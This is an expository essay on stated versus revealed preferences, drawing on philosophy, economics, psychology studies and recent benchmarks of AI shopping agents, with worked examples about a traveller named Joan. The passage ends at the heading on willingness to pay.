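# Stated desires and revealed preferences: two ways to learn what people want and to judge whether they were helped

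## What it means to say that a person wants something

Stated preferences and revealed preferences are two kinds of evidence about what a person wants. A stated preference is what someone says she wants or would choose, in an interview, a survey, a rating or a written instruction. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what she chose. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long argued over how far to trust each, and people who build software to pick songs or book travel now face the same question.

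Suppose Joan, who works in Toronto, wants a flight home to Halifax for the long weekend for under $300. She can write that down, and anyone who reads it can check afterwards whether she got it. She also wants more music like the dozen recordings she has played in the evenings for years. When a friend asks what the recordings have in common, she says they are sort of slow, but two of them aren't, and plenty of slow music bores her.

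Joan's wish for the flight is an articulable desire, a want that a person can state and answer questions about. Her liking for the music is an inarticulate taste, which is stable and shows in her choices but which she cannot describe well. Someone helping Joan will probably need to learn about each in a different way, and may also need different ways to tell whether the help worked.

### Desire, goal, preference, welfare

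Desire is the widest of these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) treats it as a state of mind with a family of typical effects. A woman who wants tea tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps returning to the idea and judges it a good one. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes the state a desire. According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire by pleasure, by the judgement that the thing is good, or by the way attention keeps going to reasons in its favour. Each theory suggests looking for different evidence. Joan's liking for her records fits the theories based on action and pleasure well, but fits the one based on attention to reasons rather badly.

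Most theories also hold that people desire states of affairs, even when they speak of wanting a thing. The tea drinker wants to drink a cup soon, so merely owning one would not satisfy her. The same entry applies this to an owl that wants a vole. There seems to be a fact about what would satisfy the owl, although the owl cannot report it. Similarly, a person's taste can be definite enough for someone else to get right or wrong, even if the person cannot describe it. When people can state what they want, they usually leave out some of the conditions. The tea drinker would object if the tea were stale or contained arsenic, and Joan did not think to mention that she would rather not spend the night in Montreal airport.

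A goal here means a desire with a recognisable end state that the person means to reach, such as Joan's flight. There is some support in the philosophy of mind for separating goals from likings. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book on how people explain actions, Carruthers holds that affective desires, the kind bound up with pleasure and displeasure, are quite distinct from goals, though many philosophers conflate the two. His distinction does not exactly match the one between desires people can put into words and desires they can't, since a craving for tea is affective but very easy to articulate.

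The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Joan can desire both a trip home and a quiet weekend in Toronto, but if she can't have both, her preference determines which one she gives up. To infer that preference from her choice, an observer has to know the choice set, meaning the options she knew about and could have chosen. It can also be unclear what she is ranking. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. An observer who has only a record of purchases would have to guess why they bought the wood.

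Welfare is how well things go for a person, and helping someone is meant to raise it. Philosophers dispute whether it consists in satisfied wishes, states of mind or material conditions. On any of these views, a preference is not necessarily a judgement of one's own welfare. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people also choose out of commitment, such as to tradition, habit or moral maxims. It concludes that one can read preferences as judgements of welfare or as the basis of choice, but not as both at once. If Joan flies home out of duty and dreads every family dinner, her booking shows the preference she acts on, but it does not show that the trip is good for her.

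### Three questions that often run together

Arguments about stated and revealed preference tend to mix up three questions: whether the person can state what she wants, whether the evidence for it is her words or her behaviour, and what standard decides whether she was helped.

Goals and tastes can each be paired with either words or behaviour, as the four combinations in Joan's case show. Pairing goals with words and tastes with behaviour is natural, and often a sensible place to start.

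| Kind of want | Evidence in words | Evidence in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A goal she can state | She writes that she wants a flight to Halifax for under $300 | She looks up the same route five evenings running and closes the page whenever the fare is above $300 |
| A taste she cannot describe | She rates thirty unfamiliar songs from one to five and gives no reasons | She replays some recordings and skips others |

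Someone who saw only the five evenings of searching could guess the route and perhaps the price limit, but the guess would be unreliable, because the same record would fit a woman pricing the trip for her sister, or one who has no limit and is waiting for fares to drop. Joan could clear this up in one sentence.

A rating is a stated preference, but a person can give one without describing their taste. Joan cannot say what she likes in general, but she can say whether she likes each song, and someone else can then look for the pattern. Asking her can still be useful even though she cannot describe what she likes.

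How much weight an answer deserves depends partly on what one takes an answer to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two readings. On one, an answer is verbal behaviour, on a par with a purchase. On the other, it is an introspective report, and the speaker has privileged access to what she reports. According to the older version of the entry, the behavioural reading can explain why some answers are untrue, since other wants, such as a wish for privacy or status, can shape what people say. False answers are hard to explain if speakers have privileged access to what they report. The behavioural reading therefore better explains why Joan tells a new colleague that she mostly listens to Bach.

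Even so, asking people what they want can reveal preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery. Joan, for example, would rather have clear weather in Halifax than fog. None of her choices will reveal this preference, but she can tell us about it.

Whether a person was helped can depend on the standard used to judge it. Suppose an assistant books Joan a $290 flight with a night in Montreal airport, when a direct one was available for $310. The assistant succeeded completely as measured by goal attainment, which is how far a person has reached an end she set beforehand. But it failed by the standard of her own choice, because she would have taken the direct flight if she had seen both. Similarly, a music service that keeps Joan listening three hours a night scores well on engagement, the recorded use of a service, but she may or may not be glad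 of those hours. The standard can also differ from the evidence used to find out what she wants. A music service could learn Joan's taste from what she replays and then ask her a month later whether she is better off for having subscribed.

### Where the behavioural account came from

The idea of inferring what people want from their choices comes from economics, where it began as an attempt to remove pleasure from the theory of decisions. Earlier economists had largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure, and that an option's utility, the amount of pleasure it yields, influences the decision. Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto attacked this view around 1900. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure quantities of pleasure, so social scientists should only rank options, without claiming how far one ranks above another.

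Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought that economists had not dropped enough of their assumptions about consumers. His 1938 paper on consumer behaviour opens with a list of assumptions that the theory had already shed, including that utility is measurable. Economists no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, but they still made claims about the rate at which a consumer will trade one good for another as she gets more of it. Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe these claims, other than that they lead to demand curves that look plausible. He wanted to "start anew" and build demand theory on what people buy at given prices and incomes, together with a condition that their choices be consistent.

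According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he also had the practical aim of telling from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left her better off, and he worked out when this is possible. Suppose Joan spends $100 a month on four records at $10 each and three concert tickets at $20 each. Records then go up to $16 and tickets come down to $12. Her old basket still costs $100, but she now buys one record and seven tickets, which also cost $100 and would have cost $150 at the old prices. Because she chose the new basket when she could still have bought the old one, an observer can conclude, without asking her, that the price change did not hurt her.

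For the method to work in this example, Joan's taste must have stayed the same between the two months. Her choices must also follow her own good, which is the assumption Sen questioned. Finally, at least one basket must have been affordable at the other month's prices. Otherwise, we could not rank the baskets from the two purchases.

Scholars disagree about how radical Samuelson meant to be. Defining preference by choice would remove mental states from the subject altogether, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists have largely declined to go that far. Drawing on Samuelson's early papers, Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist* that the usual picture of him is misleading, because from about the middle of 1938 he advocated ordinal utility, which keeps utility but uses it only to rank options. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, adds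 that revealed preference was always a broad programme with several sharply different versions, rather than a single theory. So not every economist who infers a preference from a purchase denies that people have minds.

A person's choice depends on what she believes as well as on what she wants. Someone choosing between two sweets may need little more than a liking for one of them, but a student choosing a degree course also relies on her beliefs about what each course will lead to. If Joan ignores a $250 fare because she believes the airline has gone bankrupt, an observer learns more about her beliefs than about her wants.

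### Where the goal-based account came from

The other account, from the philosophy of action, treats a desire as an attitude with a content, which the person can often report and give reasons for. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have distinguished desires from beliefs by their "direction of fit". A belief is like a statement, which must match the world to be true, while a desire is like an instruction, which the world must change to fulfil. Joan's sentence about the flight is literally an instruction.

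T. M. Scanlon links desire to reasons most clearly. He describes one central kind of desire as the insistent direction of a person's attention toward considerations that seem to count in favour of something. If someone asks Joan why she wants to go to Halifax, she says that her mother is turning eighty. If the flights sell out, a helper who knows this can tell that a train arriving in time for the party would do and that a cheap flight the week after would not. The same question about the records gets an answer close to "because I prefer them", which people rarely accept as a reason.

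Not all philosophers treat a person's words as the best guide to what she wants, though, just as not all economists rely on her behaviour. Scanlon's is a minority view, and the most widely held theory of desire ties it to action. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) describes a theory of this kind, in which desire is identified by how it combines with belief to produce action, and no particular feeling is required. Anscombe herself wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The goal-based tradition explains why a person's own account of some of her wants carries information that her behaviour lacks, but it does not provide a theory of all wanting.

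### Recommender systems and chatbots

Software has made the old question practical again. A recommender system selects or ranks items for a person, usually from records of past behaviour, such as what she clicked, how long she watched and what she skipped. A chatbot takes requests in words, and so does an AI agent, a system that acts on a person's behalf, for example by buying things. At first glance, Joan's two wants match these two kinds of product.

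*AI Can Fix Social Media’s Original Sin* (2025), an essay in the online newsletter Every, compares social media to a diner where a customer orders an egg-white omelette and the waiter, who saw her look at the cakes, brings cake. It argues that for fifteen years the internet served people whatever they looked at and clicked on, because sites had no other way to tell what people wanted. It also argues that language models can fix this, because they can respond to what people say they want.

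The essay supports this claim with an analogy, and the claim still needs to be tested. The waiter acts on a glance, and the customer gives up nothing by glancing. Samuelson's shopper pays, and gives up whatever else the money would have bought. The customer's order for an omelette is arguably better evidence than her glance even on behavioural grounds, since ordering is something she does. Later the menu offers only cakes, and from then on nothing she eats can show that she prefers cake to omelettes. The analogy is a good argument against relying on weak behavioural evidence or on choices from a set that somebody else has narrowed, but a much weaker one against inferring wants from choices in general.

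The chatbot's side of the contrast is also less clear-cut than it looks. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, describes how developers train such models on human preferences, for instance by having people rank or compare possible outputs. Li classes this as learning from revealed preferences, but on the definitions used here, a ranking that someone gives on request is a stated preference. Either way, the preference usually belongs to someone other than Joan, so the chatbot's interpretation of her sentence depends partly on what other people liked. A system that relies on what people say is also subject to the attitude-behaviour gap, the observed difference between what people say they prefer and what they do, on which Li cites research going back to 1934.

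For the flight, the essay's claim is plausible. One typed line states the price limit, which could only be guessed from five evenings of searches. For the music, it is unclear what a chatbot would restore, because Joan never had a statement for the recommender to ignore. If the chatbot asks her to describe what she likes, she will say "slow, sort of". It might learn more by playing her pairs of songs and asking which she prefers, but then it is relying more on her reactions than on her descriptions. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same people and the same task, and would set the standard of success in advance, since judging them by whether they did what the person said would strongly favor the chatbot, while judging them by hours of listening would strongly favor the recommender.

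## Deciding whether a want can be put into words

Joan's flight and her records are easy to tell apart, but many wants are harder to sort. If a friend asks Joan what kind of flat she is looking for, she will answer, but the friend cannot easily tell whether she would be happy in the flat she describes. People can fail to say what they want because they do not know what makes them like something, have never tried some of the options, or form the preference only while choosing. A helper who can tell which of these reasons applies has a better idea of what to do.

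### Not knowing why one likes something

People often give confident but mistaken reasons for their own choices. The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In a supposed consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

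In another small study from the same paper, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the word pairs but almost never mentioned them, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. In a different study, a power saw ran in the hall while students watched a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one.

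Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their reactions by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how the reactions came about. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. In one study that supports this view, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without certain descriptive passages, which made no measurable difference to its emotional impact. Readers who saw the passages said that the passages had increased the impact, and readers who had not seen them predicted almost exactly the same pattern of effects, so the first group learned nothing from introspection that others could not have guessed.

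This matters for describing a taste, because the description is a claim about causes. When Joan says she likes slow music, she is claiming that slowness is part of why she likes a recording. She could be wrong about the cause even if she is always right about which recordings she likes.

The stocking study is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. The pairs were identical, so the shoppers had no difference in quality to report, whereas Joan has gone back to the same recordings for years. Nisbett and Wilson allow that position may have been only one of several causes, and that some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Other psychologists soon objected that the paper never defined the processes that people supposedly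 cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related study found that participants did have some access to their reasons. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no empirical research programme was continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection should report in the stocking case.

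Watching the shoppers' behaviour would not have solved the problem either, because an observer would have concluded from their choices that they liked the right-hand stockings best.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

Giving reasons can change what people choose, so a helper who asks for reasons and then ignores them may still have altered the preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The jams ran from 1st to 44th in an expert ranking of 45. Students who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. Those who simply tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (a correlation of .55, according to a second-hand account, Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*). In a second study,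 with 243 students and a list of college courses, analysing reasons again moved preferences away from expert opinion, which here meant student evaluations of the courses.

But agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for a taste, because someone who enjoys the jam that experts ranked 44th has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and looked instead at whether people were happy with what they had chosen.

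They showed 43 female undergraduates five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their degree subject and career plans. All of them then rated the posters. The experimenter offered each woman a poster to take home and left the room while she picked one. Of the women who had not given reasons, 20 of 21 (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had.

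An interviewer telephoned the women an average of 25 days later and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. On a standardised score combining these answers, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied (−0.26) than those who had not (0.26).

Wilson and colleagues think the women wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about Monet's water lilies. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. They then adopted the attitude their reasons implied, and over the following weeks they returned to their original way of looking at pictures.

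On this account, women who gave reasons but still took a painting should have been as happy as women who took one without giving reasons, since both got the same kind of poster. But they were less satisfied too, at −0.10 against 0.23. These groups had only 14 and 19 women, so the difference could easily be noise. The samples in the jam and poster studies are small enough that the true effects may be much smaller or larger than the published ones.

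The poster study also does not show that people should avoid thinking about what they want. Giving reasons lowered satisfaction mainly among women who had taken few art courses, and made little difference to those who had taken more. Wilson and colleagues add that there are few plausible reasons for liking a can opener and they are probably correct, so giving them would do no harm. They also cite evidence that focusing on a feeling, without trying to explain it, does not disrupt attitudes in the same way. Joan could therefore safely tell a friend how much she enjoyed a song, but if the friend makes her justify each rating, she may start to favour songs that are easy to talk about.

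### Not having tried the options

Joan may also be unable to say whether she likes something because she has never tried it. Her evening recordings might be her favourites among all music, or only among the music she has heard. Economists usually assume that people know their own tastes. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) built a game to study what happens when people have to learn their tastes by trying things.

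The 646 players, recruited online, had a budget to spend in each of 10 or 20 rounds. They could always buy bread, worth 65 points a unit. They could also buy whichever of ten invented fruits were on offer that round. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points, but players saw only an estimate, equal to the true value plus or minus a random error, until they bought one unit. Players earned real money for their points.

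Experience corrects guesses that are too high much more reliably than guesses that are too low. Suppose bread is worth 65 points to a player, and she guesses that a fruit worth 55 is worth 75. She buys the fruit, gets 10 points less than she would have from bread, and never makes that mistake again. If she instead guesses that a fruit worth 75 is worth 55, she buys bread and never discovers that she was wrong.

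The players' behaviour followed this pattern. Only 16% of players with 10 rounds tried every fruit, compared with 50% of those with 20 rounds. By the twentieth round, players underestimated the fruits they had not tried by about 15 points on average. By the end, roughly a third of players had tried every fruit that looked better than bread, but not every fruit that actually was better. About 12% met a stricter definition, which counts only players with nothing to gain from further experiments. Fruits that appeared rarely, or alongside more attractive ones, were the most likely to remain unknown.

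So steady choices do not prove that a person knows her own taste, since she may only have stopped experimenting. An observer who relies on revealed preference could easily mistake her habit for a settled preference. Losses in the game were modest. In the last of 20 rounds, players earned 95% of what they could have earned with full knowledge, and part of the shortfall arose because they quite often slipped and bought a fruit they knew was worse than another on offer. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses with houses, jobs and partners, which are harder to sample. Their experiment does not show how often real tastes are like this, though, because it gave every player fixed values and let her learn each one in a single bite.

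### Forming the preference while choosing

A person may also have no preference about a feature until a choice brings it to her attention. Someone buying her first hiking boots cannot say how deep she wants the treads, because she has never thought about treads. Economists divide a product's features into three kinds. A buyer can check search attributes, such as price and size, before she buys. She learns about experience attributes, such as the taste of a jam, only by using the product. She cannot judge credence attributes even after use. A driver whose car runs well after a repair may never know whether the car needed it.

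*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) adapts this scheme to shopping with an AI agent. In its model of a shopper, CoPref, a feature's category depends on what the shopper needs before she can form a preference. For a search feature, a question is enough. For an experience feature, she needs to see examples, and for a credence feature, she needs an explanation, such as how viscose differs from lyocell. This changes the meaning of "credence" somewhat, since the shopper can decide once she has the explanation.

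In the model, F is the set of all features that matter to the shopper, and S is the set of features on which she has formed a preference so far. S starts small and grows whenever the agent takes the right kind of action for a feature. In earlier benchmarks, S mostly equaled F from the start, so the shopper could answer any question and an agent did best by asking a great many.

To test the model, Saracay and colleagues had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features. For each feature, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, so a helper cannot assume that a feature one shopper can specify, such as the neckline,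 is one another can specify without seeing examples.

It is less clear what those percentages measure, because Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as formed if the participant wrote anything down. The women in the poster study also wrote down views readily, and some regretted acting on what they had written.

The companion benchmark, CoShop, tests whether agents can give this kind of help. It contains 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothing, films and books. Each has a hidden target taken from a real person's record, such as the last garment that person bought. The agent can talk with the shopper for up to five turns, then recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target.

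Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when given the full list of preferences at the outset but only 27.6% in conversation, so finding items was not the main difficulty. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. The best result in any of the three domains was 56%. All five models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm what they had already made clear. When the researchers replaced one smaller model's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%, which suggests that much of the problem was how little the agents told people. Newer models may do better.

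These scores depend heavily on the simulation. A language model plays the shoppers, and purchase records determine which features each of them can talk about. If a person picked a feature much more often than its frequency in the catalogue would predict, the benchmark counts her as able to state a preference for it when asked. This rule would be wrong about Joan, who chooses her evening recordings very consistently but cannot describe them. It also classifies a book's author as a credence feature for every simulated reader, although an author is one of the easiest things for a reader to name. CoShop is therefore better evidence about how agents talk to shoppers than about which wants people can put into words.

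The paper's word for what shoppers do, "construct", raises a further difficulty, because in CoShop the right answer exists before the conversation begins and the agent only has to help the shopper reach it. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, also fixes preferences in advance, even those that arise only once the agent shows an option. A real shopper may have no prior answer. If an agent shows Joan three green sweaters and she decides that she likes green, it is hard to say whether the agent discovered her taste or gave it to her.

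### Why so few people order through AI agents

In November 2026, several companies reported that hardly anyone was using AI agents to buy from them. According to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*, agents booked four of Uber's 320 million rides in the week of Halloween. They placed several hundred orders with the food-delivery company DoorDash, and a negligible share of bookings on Airbnb. (The 320 million probably includes deliveries. Uber (2026) reported 4.1 billion trips across its whole business in the third quarter, or about 315 million a week.)

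The Uber figure is evidence against the idea that agents struggle mainly because people's tastes are too hard to put into instructions. A ride home is about as easy to specify as any want, since an address is nearly all the driver needs. If hard-to-describe tastes were the main obstacle, agents should have done well with rides, even if they failed with dinners and holiday homes.

Speed is a better explanation for rides. Uber's chief financial officer said booking a ride takes around 50 seconds, and News Anyway's *Uber Keeps AI Spending Stable as Tokens Drop and Profits Surge* (2026) reports that the app correctly predicts the destination three-quarters of the time. Typing a sentence to an agent might well take longer than accepting the prediction. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who made the same complaint about telling an agent he wanted a pizza for under $30. He had no trouble stating what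 he wanted, but thought it was more work.

Some people enjoy choosing food and travel. In another Reddit comment, which many users upvoted, someone said that thinking about what to eat is fun. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, suggested that many people like to research their own trips, and TechRadar adds that an agent cannot gauge the quality of a rental. Judging quality does involve taste, which may partly explain why people search Airbnb themselves, but the booking figures cannot distinguish this from the pleasure of looking.

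The number of people who could have used an agent also matters. In March, Uber and DoorDash were still taking part in early tests of ordering through Google's Gemini, as Retail TouchPoints' *DoorDash, Uber Test Out True Agentic Ordering in Google Gemini* (2026) describes. Four bookings would suggest much less demand if 50 million people had the option than if a few thousand did, and TechRadar doesn't give that number. Some Uber customers do hand over written instructions when the task is tedious enough. Uber's Cart Assistant fills a grocery basket from a recipe or a list, and News Anyway reports that its users' baskets are twice as large as other customers', although people may be more likely to use it when they have a lot to buy.

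### A procedure for sorting a want

The studies suggest three checks, which are a rule of thumb rather than a validated test. They work better on the separate features of a want than on the want as a whole. For example, Joan can state the rent she will pay for a flat even if she can't describe the atmosphere she wants.

1. Can she describe success beforehand, in terms that someone else could check? Joan's flight passes. "More music like this" fails, because only Joan can tell whether a song qualifies.

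2. Has she tried the options, or something close to them? If not, her answer may only be a first impression, however fluently she gives it. Where samples are cheap, she should try a few, including some that she expects to dislike slightly, since those are the errors that experience leaves uncorrected. If the problem is that she has never heard of a feature, an example or a short explanation may be enough.

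3. Do her reasons predict her later choices? Joan could write down what she thinks she likes about her recordings. Some weeks later, a friend who has seen only this note tries to predict which of twenty new songs she will play again, and another friend guesses without the note. If the first friend does no better, her reasons carry little information about her taste.

The delay in the third check is important. In the poster study, the attitudes that the women's reasons implied correlated at .93 with the ratings they gave a few minutes later, so a same-day check would have made the reasons look excellent. If Joan's note fails this check after a few weeks, a helper should set it aside and use her reactions to particular songs instead.

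## Asking people what they want

When people can put what they want into words, a helper can let them write whatever comes to mind, or she can fix the question, the options and the form of the answer in advance. The more she fixes, the easier the answers are to compare, but the more they depend on her having thought of the right things to ask about.

### Free instructions

A free instruction, like Joan's line about the flight, lets people decide what to mention, and they often bring up conditions that nobody else would have guessed. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 people who do paid research tasks through the website Prolific to write guidance for a friend who would pick tasks for them. One had no microphone or webcam set up and preferred privacy. Another avoided anything about animals because an earlier task had shown graphic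 material without warning. An observer who saw only how these two people ranked a list of tasks could easily have missed both conditions.

Rusak and colleagues then had a language model turn each text into scores for 50 tasks. Each score was the model's estimate of a probability p, from 0 to 1. At that probability, the person would be indifferent between getting the task for certain and entering a lottery that gave their favourite task with probability p and their least suitable one otherwise. The favourite came from a ranking that each person had made separately, rather than from the text.

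The model's order agreed with people's own rankings much better than chance. But those rankings were a poor yardstick, because the tasks started in random order and most people moved a few favourites to the top and left the rest roughly where they were. Sorting a random list of 50 takes about 39 moves on average, and the lists people submitted were only about 19 moves from their starting order. People who made more moves agreed more closely with the model, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from careless ranking. (They may also have written better descriptions.)

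Two days later, 704 of the participants came back and chose among up to three tasks, without knowing how each had been selected. One came from a simulated market that used their own ranking, another from a market that used the model's scores, and the third from their application for a single task. When few people competed for the same tasks, about 45% chose the task they had applied for, about 35% chose the one based on their ranking, and the fewest chose the model's. Under heavy competition, the model's task became more popular, but people most often chose the one based on their own ranking. The abstract's claim that people preferred the model's matches under heavy competition is too strong. The three markets also followed different rules, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the text. A paragraph of free text looks like an easy substitute for a long ranking that few people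 will finish, but this experiment does not show that it is a better guide to what they want.

### What the instruction leaves out

An AI agent can do exactly what an instruction says and still leave the person worse off, because the instruction omits something she cares about. This is called specification hazard, and Joan's night in Montreal airport is an example. The term comes from *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, which treats a prompt as a contract between a person and her agent. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency, so the contract is always incomplete. Economists usually worry that a hired agent will pursue his own interests, and they look for a payment scheme that discourages it. A payment scheme would not have helped Joan, because her assistant was not pursuing interests of its own.

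In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why an agent may act on the wrong preferences. The person may not have stated them fully, or the agent may have misread what the person stated. They expect better models to misread less, but people may still leave things out. Models can fill some of these gaps. An agent told that someone dislikes recording audio can reasonably guess that the person dislikes recording video too. It could also guess that few people enjoy sleeping in airports, but not that a particular traveler has to arrive before her mother's party.

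Imas and colleagues tested how well people who all want the same thing instruct agents to get it. Participants wrote prompts for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, once as buyer and once as seller. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal would give them $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus that rose with the money their agents won, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts.

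A numerical summary of the prompts' text explained about 63% of the variation in outcomes, so the variation was not just randomness in the language model. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts explained about 17%. Using better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) also reports that outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly, and it calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

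These results do not measure how often people leave out things they care about, because Imas and colleagues gave participants the goal, which was simply money. Participants could also see from practice runs when a prompt was failing. Someone who tells an agent to book a holiday has more to specify and usually gets no practice, so the results may well understate the problem.

### What a clarifying question is worth

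A clarifying question can fill in what someone left out, but it takes time and attention. Whether to ask depends on how likely the answer is to change the decision and how much that change would matter.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight. One ticket costs $900 and has a long layover, and another costs $1,050 and has none. After hearing her request, the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that avoiding the layover is worth $300 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth nothing.

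If the agent follows her stated request and buys the $900 ticket, she saves $150. But if she cares about the layover, she also loses something worth $300, which leaves her $150 worse off than with the $1,050 ticket. The expected loss is 0.7 × $150 = $105. Buying the $1,050 ticket is a mistake only if she does not care about the layover, in which case it wastes $150. The expected loss is 0.3 × $150 = $45.

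So if the agent can't ask, it should buy the more expensive ticket, even though that goes against her literal instruction. A question that she answers correctly removes the remaining $45 of expected loss, so the agent should ask if her time, her irritation and any rise in the fare while she replies add up to less than $45. An agent that would otherwise follow her instruction literally gains more from asking, up to $105.

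The question is worth more when the agent is less sure what the person wants. If the probability that the person wants the direct flight is 0.5, either ticket has an expected loss of $75, so asking is worth up to $75. At 0.95, asking is worth only $7.50, and the agent should probably book the direct flight.

The value of asking also depends on whether her answer is right. If she answers correctly 90% of the time, whichever kind of traveller she is, following her answer still leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × $150 = $15, and the question is worth $30. If she is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is $45 again and asking gains nothing. The wording therefore matters. Almost everyone will say yes to "Do you mind long layovers?", so the agent learns very little from the answer. It learns more by asking "Would you pay $150 more to avoid nine hours in Chicago?" because that is the decision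 it faces.

### Interviews and ratings

An interview is a series of such questions, with the interviewer choosing the subjects and following up on the answers. It can bring out limits and exceptions that people know but would not think to write down. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, the prices they wanted, and any other instructions they had. AI agents then traded on their behalf. Each employee had a $100 budget and knew that the exchanges would really take place, so they had reason to answer carefully. However, Anthropic's staff are unusually willing to rely on AI and may be better than most people at telling it what they want.

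Interviews have two weaknesses that a written instruction largely avoids. An interviewer who keeps asking why can shift people's tastes toward whatever is easy to explain, as happened with the posters. People also adjust their answers to look good when someone is listening, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) surveyed University of Maryland graduates and checked their answers against university records. Graduates admitted to embarrassing facts, such as poor grades, more readily in a web questionnaire than to an interviewer on the telephone. A chatbot may also get franker answers than a person would, unless users suspect that someone at the company reads them.

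Ratings don't require people to give reasons, which suits a taste like Joan's, but they are a weak guide to trade-offs. If she gives five stars both to a concert and to a weekend in Halifax, nobody can tell from the ratings which she would give up for the other. Two people who like something equally may also rate it differently, one giving it four stars and the other three.

People's ratings are easily influenced by what they see while giving them. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films they had already rated. Next to some films, they showed a predicted rating that they had secretly raised or lowered. The users' new ratings shifted toward the false predictions.

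### Choosing between described options

To measure trade-offs, researchers usually ask people to choose between described options. A traveller might see a dozen pairs of tickets that differ in price, layover and departure time, and pick one from each pair. One choice reveals little, but together her choices show how much of one feature she will give up for another.

A common way to analyse the choices gives each ticket a score that adds up its features. Suppose the score that best fits the traveller's choices is −0.01 for each dollar of the price and −3 for a long layover. A layover then counts as much against a ticket as $300 on the price, because 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. The model also allows for inconsistency. It takes the probability of choosing ticket A over ticket B to be

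P(A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

The $1,050 direct ticket scores −10.5 and the $900 ticket scores −9 − 3 = −12. The difference is 1.5, so she should pick the direct ticket about 82% of the time.

The method can estimate a trade-off that the traveller could not have put a number on if asked, but only between features included in the descriptions. If the researcher never mentions which airport the plane lands at, the traveller's choices can't show whether she cares about it, however many she makes. The method is of little use for Joan's recordings because nobody knows which features to list.

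Describing the same facts differently can also change people's answers, an effect known as framing. Levin and Gaeth (1988) found that people thought better of minced beef labelled "75% lean" than of the same beef labelled "25% fat". The difference shrank when people tasted the meat. So framing may distort answers most when people have only a description to go on, as in most questions asked before a purchase.

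### Stated willingness to pay

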